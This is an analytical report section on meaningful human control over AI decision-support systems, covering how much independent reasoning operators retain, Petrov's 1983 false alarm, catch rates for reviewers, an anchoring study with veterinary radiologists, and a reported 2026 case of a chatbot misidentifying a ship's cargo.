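# Meaningful human control of AI decision support: how much independent reasoning an operator needs

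## What the operator controls, and the four operations of thinking

An AI decision support system is software that supplies analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who then makes the decision. This person, the operator, is formally free to accept, change or reject what the software proposes. For example, a radiologist may read a scan on which the software has already circled a shadow, or a caseworker may open a family's file and find a risk score at the top. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned on military uses, describes tools that inform choices about whom to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and what an enemy will do next. Older systems follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input. Newer ones use machine learning to match new data against patterns in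 their training data, and users have more trouble predicting or explaining their output.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them, from decision support systems, which give advice that a person can, by design, accept, revise or reject. The operator of a decision support system therefore has formal control of the decision, but may depend on the software for the facts of the case, the background knowledge that gives those facts meaning, and the reasoning that leads from them to a recommendation. How much of that work must the operator still be able to do alone for the control to be real?

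The power to reject covers only the last of many steps. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the report for the ICRC, points out that one complex system can combine several analyses into a single output where people used to take part in each. The operator then has to decide whether to trust the system, which becomes harder the more steps the software has merged. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* describes commanders who stay "nominally in charge" while the software narrows the options they perceive and ranks the targets they look at first.

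There is a respectable case for handing the earlier steps to the system when the larger choices left to people don't depend on the details it handles. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a perfect world in which the system takes the technical and tactical minutiae and people spend their time on larger choices, such as whether an operation complies with the law of war. In practice, those choices often depend on the minutiae. For example, whether a strike is lawful depends on who is in the building, which is the sort of detail the software has taken over.

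### Meaningful human control, from weapons to advice

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the dispute over autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, put it at the centre of *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy. A minister had assured the House of Lords that weapons would always operate under human control. Yet a Ministry of Defence doctrine note of 2011 imagined a drone that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor, who authorises the attack, and then remarked that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors. If the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles, the note added, this would be entirely legal. Article 36 replied that "human control" by itself excludes almost nothing, since a human sets some parameters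 for even the most autonomous weapon. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and named three requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners need to know the context of the target area, the mission's objectives, the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon there, and why any specific object has come up as a target.
- Action: a person must take a positive step to start the attack.
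- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The first requirement applies to the advice a commander receives as well as to the weapon, because a commander who needs to know why an object is on the list is working from a list that somebody or something else drew up. Article 36 (2015) later made the point more briefly to British members of parliament, writing that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

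UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, noticed that people were repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks", so some meant control over a weapon system, others control over its critical functions, and others control over each attack. The same ambiguity affects decision support. A hospital that tests its diagnostic software every quarter and can switch it off has control over the system, but the physician on duty may still lack control over one patient's diagnosis. This section is about the physician's control.

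Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for diplomats meeting in Geneva, reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that people broadly find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The second premise applies equally to decision support. Roff and Moyes then listed what strengthens control over any technology: it should be predictable, reliable and transparent; its user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context; people should be able to act and intervene in time; and someone should be accountable. They acknowledged that "meaningful" was mainly a placeholder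 for a definition still to come, and that where to draw the line would be a political decision. Their list requires the user to understand, but it does not specify how much, or how much of that understanding may come from the machine.

Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology tried to supply the missing theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, first explained why it is not enough to have a person "in the loop". The person may lack the information or the options to influence the process, like someone whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. Or the person may make a real causal difference and still lack the psychological capacity to respond appropriately, or have no grasp of what the system can really do. To say what more control takes, they borrowed the notion of "guidance control" from John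 Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will. Roughly, I control an action in this sense when it comes from my own capacity to recognise reasons and respond to them, whatever caused me to have that capacity. Applied to machines, the notion yields two necessary conditions, which Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate for the combined system of people and software:

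- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: at least one relevant person, who designs the system or interacts with it, has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, its capabilities and its possible effects.

They illustrate tracking with a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity, so it tracks only the temperature. When an operator approves every recommendation, the decisions change only with the software's output, and the operator's own judgment has no effect on them. If the software responds well to the right reasons, the decisions may still be good and the tracking condition may even hold, but the operator contributes nothing to either result.

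The tracing condition also has a gap when applied to decision support. It requires that at least one person have the relevant understanding, and that person may be a designer. This seems about right for an automatic brake, because the engineer understood the physics and the driver does not need to. But the designer of a system that produces target lists or child-protection scores does not know the particular building or family, and only someone who deals with the case can know what is unusual about it. So although the 2018 theory does not itself specify what the operator must keep, it implies that the operator needs some of the understanding whenever the relevant facts are specific to the case.

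Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, applied the concept to advice-giving software, with a negotiation assistant as their example. They doubt that a person can check such software alone, because a fraud-detection program may analyse thousands of records a second, and a person who tries to reflect on its conduct independently will be overloaded and understand the situation poorly. They also oppose leaving moral reflection to the software. They propose joint reflection, in which software and person monitor each other, explain themselves and contest each other's conclusions, and humans control the final agreement. This is a serious alternative to requiring independent reasoning, but it assumes that the person can tell a good explanation from a bad one, and that ability has to come from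 somewhere other than the explanation.

Amoroso and colleagues examine what they call the "extended" problem of meaningful human control through military decision support, including nuclear early warning and the reported use of targeting software in Gaza. In earlier work on autonomous weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini had given the human three roles: to catch failures, to bear accountability and to exercise moral agency. Although a person always takes the final decision in decision support, Amoroso and colleagues argue that time pressure, overload and incentives from above often rule out any real verification or dissent, which reduces the first role to a façade. They therefore propose a requirement, modelled on one the ICRC had framed for autonomous weapons, that decision-makers be in a position to assess whether the system's perceptual inferences are true, to form considered judgments about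 its recommendations, to evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them, and to filter the information and advice.

Each of those four clauses names something a person has to be able to do, which makes the definition better than one based on a person's place in a chain of command. Following it, this report uses "meaningful human control" to mean control in which a person's informed judgment shapes the outcome, as opposed to formal approval alone. The definition doesn't settle how much of the ability must belong to the person. For example, an operator might assess an inference by consulting a second screen of the same software.

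### Acquiring, storing, manipulating, retrieving

Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay in the *Stanford International Policy Review*, centres on cognitive autonomy, a concept from an earlier article on human-centred warfare co-written with Bradley Boyd. Cognitive autonomy is the ability to determine when a choice should stand and when it should change, based on a thorough understanding of the context, the influences at work and the desired outcome. The concern is that operators gradually lose this ability as they come to depend on software that acquires, processes and presents information. The essay argues that meaningful oversight is plausible if people keep independent inputs, but may be an illusion if they rely on the same inputs as the machine, in which case they have outsourced "acquiring, storing, manipulating, and retrieving information".

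In practice, people are unlikely to depend wholly on the machine or to reason completely independently of it. The essay describes a spectrum between these extremes and asks how much cognitive autonomy people should retain, and in what contexts. Its answer is "Sometimes a lot. Sometimes very little", which it acknowledges is a normative judgment that needs more precision. It argues against having the operator control only the end state, the result to be achieved, while the machine chooses the route. A process that goes astray produces an end state nobody intended, and a person who has lost the "why" cannot correct it. This argument is plausible but brief. It is not based on any experiment, and for some routine tasks checking the result is enough.

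The essay names the four operations but does not define them. Judging a real operator requires more precise definitions, which a hospital case can help supply. Suppose software recommends a drug dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and the electronic record does not mention the kidney failure.

*Acquiring* is taking in information about the case from outside one's own head. A physician who asks the patient about kidney trouble or notices swollen ankles is acquiring information. A physician who reads the software's summary is too, but through the system. The capacity to acquire without the system is the ability to get facts relevant to the decision in some other way.

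*Storing* is keeping information in one's own memory until it is needed. Some of this information is general, such as the fact that the kidneys clear this drug, and some concerns the case, such as what the patient said yesterday. A paper handbook on the ward is hard to classify. It does not depend on the software, but consulting it is acquiring, and people consult it only if they already know there is something to look up.

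*Manipulating* is working on information to get something that was not given, by comparing, calculating, inferring or weighing considerations. The physician knows that the patient's kidneys are weak and that the kidneys clear the drug, and concludes from the two facts together that the recommended dose will build up in the blood.

*Retrieving* is bringing stored information to mind when it bears on the decision. It is different from storing. A physician who can explain how the body clears the drug when asked directly has stored that knowledge, but may never recall it when given a confident recommendation at the end of a shift, without being asked. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Amoroso and colleagues quote, wrote that information a person does not retrieve from memory "might as well not exist".

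Retained capacity is what the operator can still do in each of the four operations without the system. It can differ from one operation to another, so a single measure can't capture it. Human-factors engineers draw similar distinctions when they grade automation by stage and level. An operator may reason very well but have no independent source of facts, while another who can observe the patient directly may have forgotten the pharmacology. The operations also depend on one another. A physician who never learned how the body clears the drug can't recall that knowledge, and probably won't think to ask about the patient's kidneys.

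The purpose of the profile is cognitive autonomy. An operator has cognitive autonomy over a decision when the four operations together are enough to judge whether the recommendation should stand. This doesn't require redoing the system's work. The physician in the example could not have reproduced the software's calculation, but needed only one question and one piece of pharmacology to see that the dose was wrong. If "thorough understanding" in the essay's definition meant understanding everything, no operator of a complex system would qualify, and hardly anyone would have qualified even before the software was introduced.

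### Having a capacity, using it, and being in charge

Operators may have a capacity without using it. A physician who could work out a dose, for example, may simply sign off on the one the system recommends. Watching operators work without the system tests whether they have the capacity, but testing whether they use it requires watching them work with the system on. Good results on the first test do not guarantee good results on the second. One reason unrelated to skill, according to Amoroso and colleagues, is that operators expect personal blame if they override the system and the override goes wrong, but can blame the machine if they let a bad recommendation through.

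Automation bias falls under use. It is the tendency to follow a system's advice despite available evidence that the advice is wrong. Definitions differ on whether such evidence must be available. Amoroso and colleagues require it, describing deference despite warning signals or "retrievable information to the contrary". The Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) defines the bias more broadly, as the tendency to accept computer outputs without question. Under the broader definition, an operator who approves a correct recommendation without reading it is already biased. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates two failures that look identical from outside. An operator who follows the advice despite having contrary evidence within reach shows automation bias, while one who has no means of finding or recognising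 that evidence lacks capacity, and a warning about bias will not help.

The two failures can reinforce each other, though. Australian National University researchers describe automation bias as making people less likely to use their own expertise and to maintain it. If that is right, operators will lose capacity they don't use, and an organisation that assesses them only in their first year will overestimate what they retain.

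Authority is also different from the ability to control a system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from research on shared control that a person's ability to control a system should be no smaller than their authority over it, and their authority no smaller than their responsibility. A hiring manager who has the final say but merely signs off on the software's shortlist has more authority than ability, as does a driver with full authority over an automated car whose skills have decayed from lack of practice. "Ability" here is broader than retained capacity because it includes tools and time as well as skill. An operator with excellent software and plenty of time may therefore have a great deal of ability in this sense, but almost none when the software is wrong.

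The Stanford essay similarly separates agency from reasoning. It uses "agency" to mean control over one's actions, which a person can have in full even when the reasoning behind those actions comes from elsewhere. Its example is choice architecture, the number and kind of options that someone arranges for another person to choose from. A commander who picks freely among three strike plans has exercised agency. If the software left out the plan to wait, the commander may never notice, even though that omission had already settled the most important part of the decision.

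By the engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition, situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. It is a state of mind at a particular moment, and good displays are supposed to produce it, so it cannot substitute for retained capacity. An operator can have a detailed picture of the situation that comes entirely from the screen and therefore includes any errors on the screen.

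Lastly, explainability is a property of the software. Roff and Moyes ask that users be able to question a system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions. This helps users who can evaluate the answer, but for those who can't, an explanation is just more output to accept. Holland Michel worries about operators who are willing to engage with a complex system's output but unable to. Conversely, a person may have good grounds for thinking a result false without knowing how the system reached it.

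### Petrov's alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was in roughly that position shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. He was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from satellites monitoring American missile fields. The alarm sounded for one launch, and then for four more. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors, and no missiles came. Investigators later found that the satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds as a launch. The equipment was far from machine learning, but Petrov, like a modern operator, had to decide what to make of a computer's conclusion.

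The two fullest accounts in English are based on interviews with Petrov, one by David Hoffman in the *Washington Post* in 1999 and one by the BBC in 2013. They agree on the outline of events but differ on what persuaded him.

Petrov's other sources did not confirm an attack, but they did not disprove one either. In Hoffman's account, Soviet ground radars, which a separate command centre controlled, showed no sign of an attack. This evidence was independent because it did not pass through the satellite or its computer. It was also weak at first, because radar cannot detect missiles beyond the horizon and would have picked up real ones only some minutes after the satellites did. In the BBC's account, a different group of operators monitoring American missile forces told Petrov that they had registered nothing, but they were a support service, and protocol required him to base his decision on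 the computer readouts.

He relied more on what he already knew. His training had taught him that an American first strike would be massive, meant to overwhelm Soviet defences at one blow. He also knew how the warning system worked. He told the BBC that a detected launch had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checking, and that the strength and clarity of the alert made him suspicious because he doubted that a target could pass all of them under those conditions. The display in front of him showed none of this and gave the warning the highest possible reliability rating.

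Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve a great many missiles, and the system showed only five, so a fault was a better explanation than an attack. Five launches would be a much more likely reading from a faulty sensor than from an American attack, so the observation shifts the odds towards a fault. How far it shifts them depends on the stored premise that a first strike would be large. If American planners had intended a small opening strike to blind the Soviet command, the same inference would have been just as reasonable but would have led him to the wrong answer. Petrov seems to have recognised this, since he later put his confidence at about even.

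Petrov also had to recall all of this in time. A missile would have taken less than half an hour from launch to impact, and his superiors needed most of that time. According to Hoffman, Petrov decided within about five minutes. Petrov told the BBC that no rule limited how long he could think, but that everyone knew each second of delay took time away from the leadership. He also said that for a while he could not move from his chair. If an officer had stored the doctrine about massive strikes just as well but remembered it ten minutes later, it would have been too late to use.

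Popular accounts call Petrov's decision a hunch, and he encouraged this by telling Hoffman that he had a funny feeling in his gut. In the same interview he gave the argument about the five missiles. Both descriptions may be true, since people often reach a conclusion before they can explain it. But he gave that interview 16 years after the event, and spoke to the BBC 30 years after it, when he had already been proved right, so some of his reasoning may have become tidier in the retelling. The stakes are also disputed. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither side would have used nuclear weapons on the basis of a single system's warning, without confirmation from radars, satellites and intelligence reports. If so, Petrov's report was one safeguard among several, and the common claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war is too strong.

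Petrov's formal position was almost the reverse of the hiring manager's. He had no authority to launch anything. His job was to classify an alarm and pass it on, and the protocol, as he described it to the BBC, told him to go by the readouts. He had more capacity than his role required, and he used it to go against the procedure. The officers who shared his duties presumably knew the same doctrine and could have counted the five missiles as well as he did. Petrov thought most of them would have reported an attack, because they were career soldiers trained to give and obey orders, and he was the only one on the team with a civilian education.

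## Acquiring information: when a human check is independent of the system

Petrov had something that many operators of newer systems lack: a second source, the ground radars, that a fault in the satellite could not affect. In terms of the four operations, he could acquire information about the case without the system. The Stanford FSI essay's warning about illusory oversight rests on this capacity, but the essay makes the point in a couple of sentences and moves on. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

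1. A check adds assurance only if it can fail differently from what it checks.
2. An operator who sees only the system's inputs tends to fail when the system fails.
3. So an operator who sees only the system's inputs may add little or no assurance, however sincerely that operator reviews each recommendation.

The conclusion is only as strong as "tends to" in the second premise. The first premise is true, but too lenient to be of much use by itself. Remeasuring a table with a ruler that has lost its first centimetre gives the same wrong length and a little more confidence in it. Remeasuring does help against a slip of the hand, because a hand rarely slips the same way twice. A check can therefore closely resemble the thing it checks and still be useful, as long as it would not repeat the error that actually occurred. But failing differently isn't enough. The approval of a reviewer who rejects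 one recommendation in twenty by drawing lots is worthless, even though that reviewer will fail in different places from the system.

### What a second opinion is worth

The missing condition comes from the philosophy of expertise. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a layperson who has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe but cannot judge the subject directly. The layperson can look at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, signs of bias and their track records. Counting the experts on each side seems the simplest method, but Goldman gives two cases in which it misleads. In one, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. In the other, someone hears a rumour from one person and then from three more who had no access to the facts, so the first person's word may be some evidence but the other three add none.

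The formal version uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose one expert, X, believes a claim, and then a second expert, Y, turns out to believe it as well. Y's agreement changes the odds that the claim is true in this way:

odds after Y agrees = odds before × (probability that Y agrees if X is right ÷ probability that Y agrees if X is wrong)

The guru's follower is certain to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement with X is evidence for X's claim only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

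In decision support, X is the system, Y is the operator, and agreement is the operator's approval of a recommendation. The condition requires only that the operator be less likely to approve a wrong recommendation than a right one. The operator need not work in isolation or ignore the recommendation. A reviewer who decides by drawing lots or who approves everything does not meet the condition.

Zach Barnett reaches a similar result by considering what an observer should have expected. If the observer could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief provides only as much evidence as one of their beliefs alone. A hospital that knows its night physician will sign every recommendation therefore learns nothing from the signatures. This holds only if the prediction is certain. A physician who approves 99 recommendations in 100 may be inattentive, or may be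 reviewing a system that is wrong once in 100, and the hospital cannot tell which from the approval rate.

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing. His objection has some force for decision support. If followers are good at choosing gurus, their choice is some evidence about the guru. Likewise, when a hospital buys a diagnostic system after careful trials, the purchase is evidence that the system's advice is usually right. But that evidence concerns the system in general, and the hospital had it before today's patient arrived. The physician's approval of today's recommendation adds to that evidence only if the physician might have rejected a wrong one.

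An operator can also defer selectively. For example, an operator who has learned that the software does badly on night-time images might reject more of its night-time results. This operator has no independent facts about any single image, but may still reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and so meet Goldman's condition without a second source.

### One thousand recommendations

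Two rates describe how well an operator meets the condition. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that the operator rejects. The operator's approval is evidence that a recommendation is correct only when the catch rate is higher than the false rejection rate.

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong, a reviewer with sources the system lacks might reject 70 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. A reviewer who has only the system's information, and cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, might reject 5% of each kind out of general caution, or 5 wrong ones and 45 right ones.

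| | No reviewer | Reviewer with other sources | Reviewer who rejects 5% of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 of 900 | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Recommendations approved | 1,000 | 885 | 950 |
| Wrong ones among those approved | 100 (10%) | 30 (3.4%) | 95 (10%) |

Each reviewer rejects 45 good recommendations, but only the reviewer with other sources reduces the share of errors among approvals, by about two thirds. Before review, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 9 to 1. Approval by the reviewer with other sources multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, which gives 28.5 to 1. Approval by the cautious reviewer multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, so they stay at 9 to 1.

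More caution of the same kind would not help. If that reviewer rejected 30% of the 1,000 recommendations, 70 of the remaining 700 would be wrong, which is still 10%. An organisation can easily log how often its operators overrule the software, but a large number of rejections does not prove real oversight, because the catch rate could still be anything from excellent to useless. To measure the catch rate, the organisation has to know which recommendations were wrong, either because the truth came out later or because somebody planted the errors.

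Rejecting a correct recommendation can also do harm. Counting both kinds of mistake, the system alone makes 100, the system with the well-informed reviewer 75 (30 bad approvals and 45 bad rejections), and the system with the cautious reviewer 140. If both kinds did equal harm, the cautious reviewer would be worse than no reviewer. With one recommendation in ten wrong, a reviewer would then reduce total harm only if the catch rate were more than nine times the false rejection rate. The two harms are seldom equal, though. A commander could reasonably accept many false rejections for each error caught, because a mistaken refusal to bomb a building leaves time to look again and a mistaken bombing does not. A physician in an emergency may not be able to accept as many, because refusing the right drug can also kill.

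### The same information, read differently

None of this shows that the well-informed reviewer needs other sources. People and machines process the same input differently, and that difference may be enough to make the human check independent. This is an objection to the argument's second premise, that an operator who sees the same inputs as the system tends to fail along with it.

Adversarial examples are the standard demonstration. These are inputs that somebody has altered slightly, in a way chosen to make a machine-learning system misclassify them. In the best-known case, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda made a classifier almost certain that the animal was a gibbon. To a person, the two pictures look the same. A reviewer who had only the altered photograph, and therefore exactly the classifier's input, would catch the error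 at a glance. (Later work at Google found that some alterations also misled people who saw the images for less than a tenth of a second, so the human advantage depends partly on having time to look.)

This counterexample to the premise succeeds, but it does so because the photograph contained the information needed to correct the error. Suppose the photograph is unaltered but four years old, and the warehouse in it has since become a clinic. The person and the classifier will both see a warehouse, and both will be wrong about what stands there now. This is a shared-input error, which the system and operator both make because they rely on the same faulty information. Looking at the photograph more carefully won't correct it, so somebody has to visit, telephone, or find a newer picture.

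The second premise is true of errors in the information but often false of errors in the processing. The value of an operator who sees only the system's inputs depends on the mix of these errors. If 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations come from bad information and 20 from bad processing of good information, such an operator, reasoning flawlessly and never rejecting a right recommendation, can catch the 20. That leaves 80 errors among 980 approvals, or 8.2%. If the proportions are reversed, the same operator catches 80 and leaves 20 errors among 920 approvals, or 2.2%. The Stanford essay's warning fits the first system well and the second badly. To know which kind it has, an organisation must examine where its past errors came from. Better processing by the software tends to move a system towards the first kind, because a larger share of the remaining errors will come from bad information.

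The two kinds of error are not perfectly distinct. Inputs sometimes contain evidence of their own faults. If a photograph dated July shows snow on the roofs, an operator who knows the local climate can reject it without a second source. Conversely, operators who supposedly have "the same data" as the system often have only its summary of the data, so they also rely on much of its processing. A reviewer who sees the label "gibbon" and a confidence score, but never the picture, cannot recognize the panda by sight.

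It can also be hard to tell whether a second source is independent of the first. Goldman describes a variant of the guru case in which a small elite of opinion-makers settles what a much larger community believes. Databases can likewise share an origin. If an operator confirms a location in two databases that both copied it from one old survey, the survey is still the only evidence for it. A second AI model that reads the same files does not independently confirm the location either. To judge whether a source is independent, the operator has to know where its contents came from, but software that merges many feeds into one output hides this information.

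But an independent source can be useful without being very accurate. If a telephone call to someone near the site exposes only 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations and wrongly leads the operator to reject 9 of the 900 right ones, errors among approvals still fall from 10% to 7.3%. The Soviet radars were a similarly weak independent source in the first minutes of Petrov's alarm.

### Judging before the advice appears

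An operator with good judgment may stop using that judgment once the system's advice is on the screen. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which information that comes early pulls later judgments towards it. One remedy is to have operators commit to an answer before the software shows its own. This gives them no new information about the case, but it keeps their reasoning separate from the machine's.

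Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the remedy on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each X-ray showed. The researchers favoured difficult images, on which earlier readers had disagreed. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's predictions together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the predictions, and could then revise. The researchers judged answers against the majority view of 10 to 13 expert radiologists who had labelled the same images independently.

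Seeing the advice from the start did pull judgments towards it. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. A finer test compared X-rays just below and just above 60% confidence, the threshold at which the AI displayed a flag. These X-rays should hardly differ otherwise, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at the threshold suggests an effect of the flag rather than a difference in the dogs' condition. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points for those who saw the flag at once and 11 for those who judged first. Since the judge-first group seldom changed its answers after seeing the flags, most of its 11-point jump probably has some other cause, so the 13-point difference between the groups is the safer estimate of anchoring.

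The effect was much weaker for flagged findings that call for immediate care. The two groups reported 67% and 65% of these, compared with 76% and 65% of the other flagged findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the critical findings and gave less weight to the flag. They made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it is more a good hypothesis for another study than a finding.

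The experiment also tests the second premise, because the radiologists and the AI worked from the same X-rays. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at the findings on which experts seldom disagree, where the reference answers are most reliable. When the AI was wrong about one of these findings, the radiologists who saw its answer immediately were right 62% of the time, and those who judged first were right 66% of the time. These figures are catch rates, because each answer was either "present" or "absent". The matching false rejection rates were 4% and 6%. These rates are not far from those of the reviewer with other sources in the worked example, even though the radiologists had no other sources.

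When the AI missed a finding that was present, the two groups still reported it 73% and 75% of the time. Every answer on the form started at "no", so reporting these findings took a deliberate change. The default may have inflated the radiologists' success against false alarms, which were most of the AI's errors, because a radiologist who ignored the question would have been counted as catching them. Still, differences in processing evidently let people catch many errors when they share the system's inputs, at least among specialists with a median of nine years' experience.

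The experiment could not detect shared-input errors, because the experts who supplied the correct answers had looked at the same X-rays. If an image failed to show a tumour, or carried another dog's name, the AI, the participants and the reference panel would all have agreed, and the analysis would have counted them all as right. Many evaluations of decision support have this limitation, because the cheapest way to get correct answers is to ask experts to label the system's own inputs. A catch rate measured this way covers only processing errors.

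With 19 participants, the study was too small to settle whether judging first produces better decisions. Applied to the 1,000 recommendations, the two groups' rates imply that the radiologists who saw the advice at once would approve 38 wrong ones and reject 36 right ones, while those who judged first would approve 34 wrong ones and reject 54 right ones. Judging first therefore gives a slightly lower error rate among approvals (3.9% against 4.2%), which is the measure that matters for safety, but more mistakes in total (88 against 74). These differences may be due to chance, since the standard errors on the two catch rates are 2 and 4 points. Over all findings, the two groups' accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% and 90%, and the AI alone scored 94%.

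The radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI's advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, including only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They also rated the advice as less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less inclined to want a colleague's opinion. Fogliato and colleagues cite psychological research that would explain this. People find it hard to reverse a decision, look for evidence that confirms it, and tend to feel more regret after a reversal even when it improves the outcome. The judge-first routine therefore produced two independent opinions, but the AI's rarely changed the radiologists' answers. An organisation that adopts this routine needs some rule for disagreements, such as sending them to a third person who does not know which opinion came from the AI.

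Experiments with lay participants, reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues, have had mixed results. Green and Chen found marginal gains in predictive performance when people recorded their own judgment before seeing the advice. In a similar set-up, Fogliato and other co-authors found no anchoring and no difference in performance. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who judged first relied less on wrong advice. Related devices, such as showing advice only on request or making the software appear to load slowly, also reduced reliance but took extra time. The radiologists who judged first took no longer on average, at about 190 seconds per image in both groups, but individual speeds varied so widely that a modest delay could have gone unnoticed.

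Whether or not judging first improves accuracy, the provisional answers provide a running record of what each operator can do without the system. An organisation that keeps them can estimate catch rates from ordinary work and notice if an operator's own judgment starts to get worse. The experiments did not set out to study this use.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that a special operations analyst had produced it with the help of AI, and that the analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident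 for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises CNN's findings about the analyst's role. The analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and returned a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other finished product. Goldman warns that a layperson may take smooth delivery as a sign of expertise, although well-coached witnesses have it too. Commanders were in a similar position because they could see the conclusion and the format, but could not tell from either that a chatbot had produced the conclusion from the evidence.

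The whole account comes from anonymous sources, and some details have fewer sources than others. Four people familiar with the episode described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and one other source said military aircraft were in the air. Only one person said that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the Special Operations Command for the Pacific answered its questions.

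Later coverage adds less support than its volume suggests because, as with Goldman's rumour, the reports aren't independent. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) carries a news agency's summary of CNN's story, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes paragraphs from it. The official reaction also depends on press reports. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to investigate. In their letter, the senators cite public reports about the ship and about outdated map data behind an American strike at Minab in Iran, and they call the chatbot's error only "potential". A reader who has seen the story in five places is still relying on CNN's reporting, though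 CNN did have four sources.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but the narrower definition requires that evidence against the advice was available, and the public facts don't establish that it was. If the manifest listed ordinary machine parts and the analyst never read it, this was automation bias. But if the manifest was ambiguous and the analyst had no other way to find out what was on board, more vigilance would not have helped.

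Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its origins. This seems right, and it suggests that the first thing an operator needs to find out is often where the claim on the screen came from. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources described comparable errors before this one and said there were no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification.

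As Keating points out, CNN's report does not explain how the officials found the error. They may have obtained separate information about the cargo from a port, an informant or another agency. If so, the episode supports the shared-input argument almost perfectly, since everyone who depended on the chatbot's material missed the error until officials with another source corrected it. Or the officials may have gone back to the intelligence the analyst had given the chatbot and read it properly. In that case the inputs were sound but the processing was faulty, and a careful person with no independent source could have stopped the operation weeks earlier or on the day the analyst wrote the report.

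## Storing and retrieving information: what must stay known without the system

An independent source is useful only if the operator thinks to consult it. An operator who handles hundreds of recommendations can't telephone the site or examine the patient for every one, so most checks start because a recommendation looks odd. It looks odd because it conflicts with something the operator knows and remembers at that moment.

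### Knowing what normal looks like

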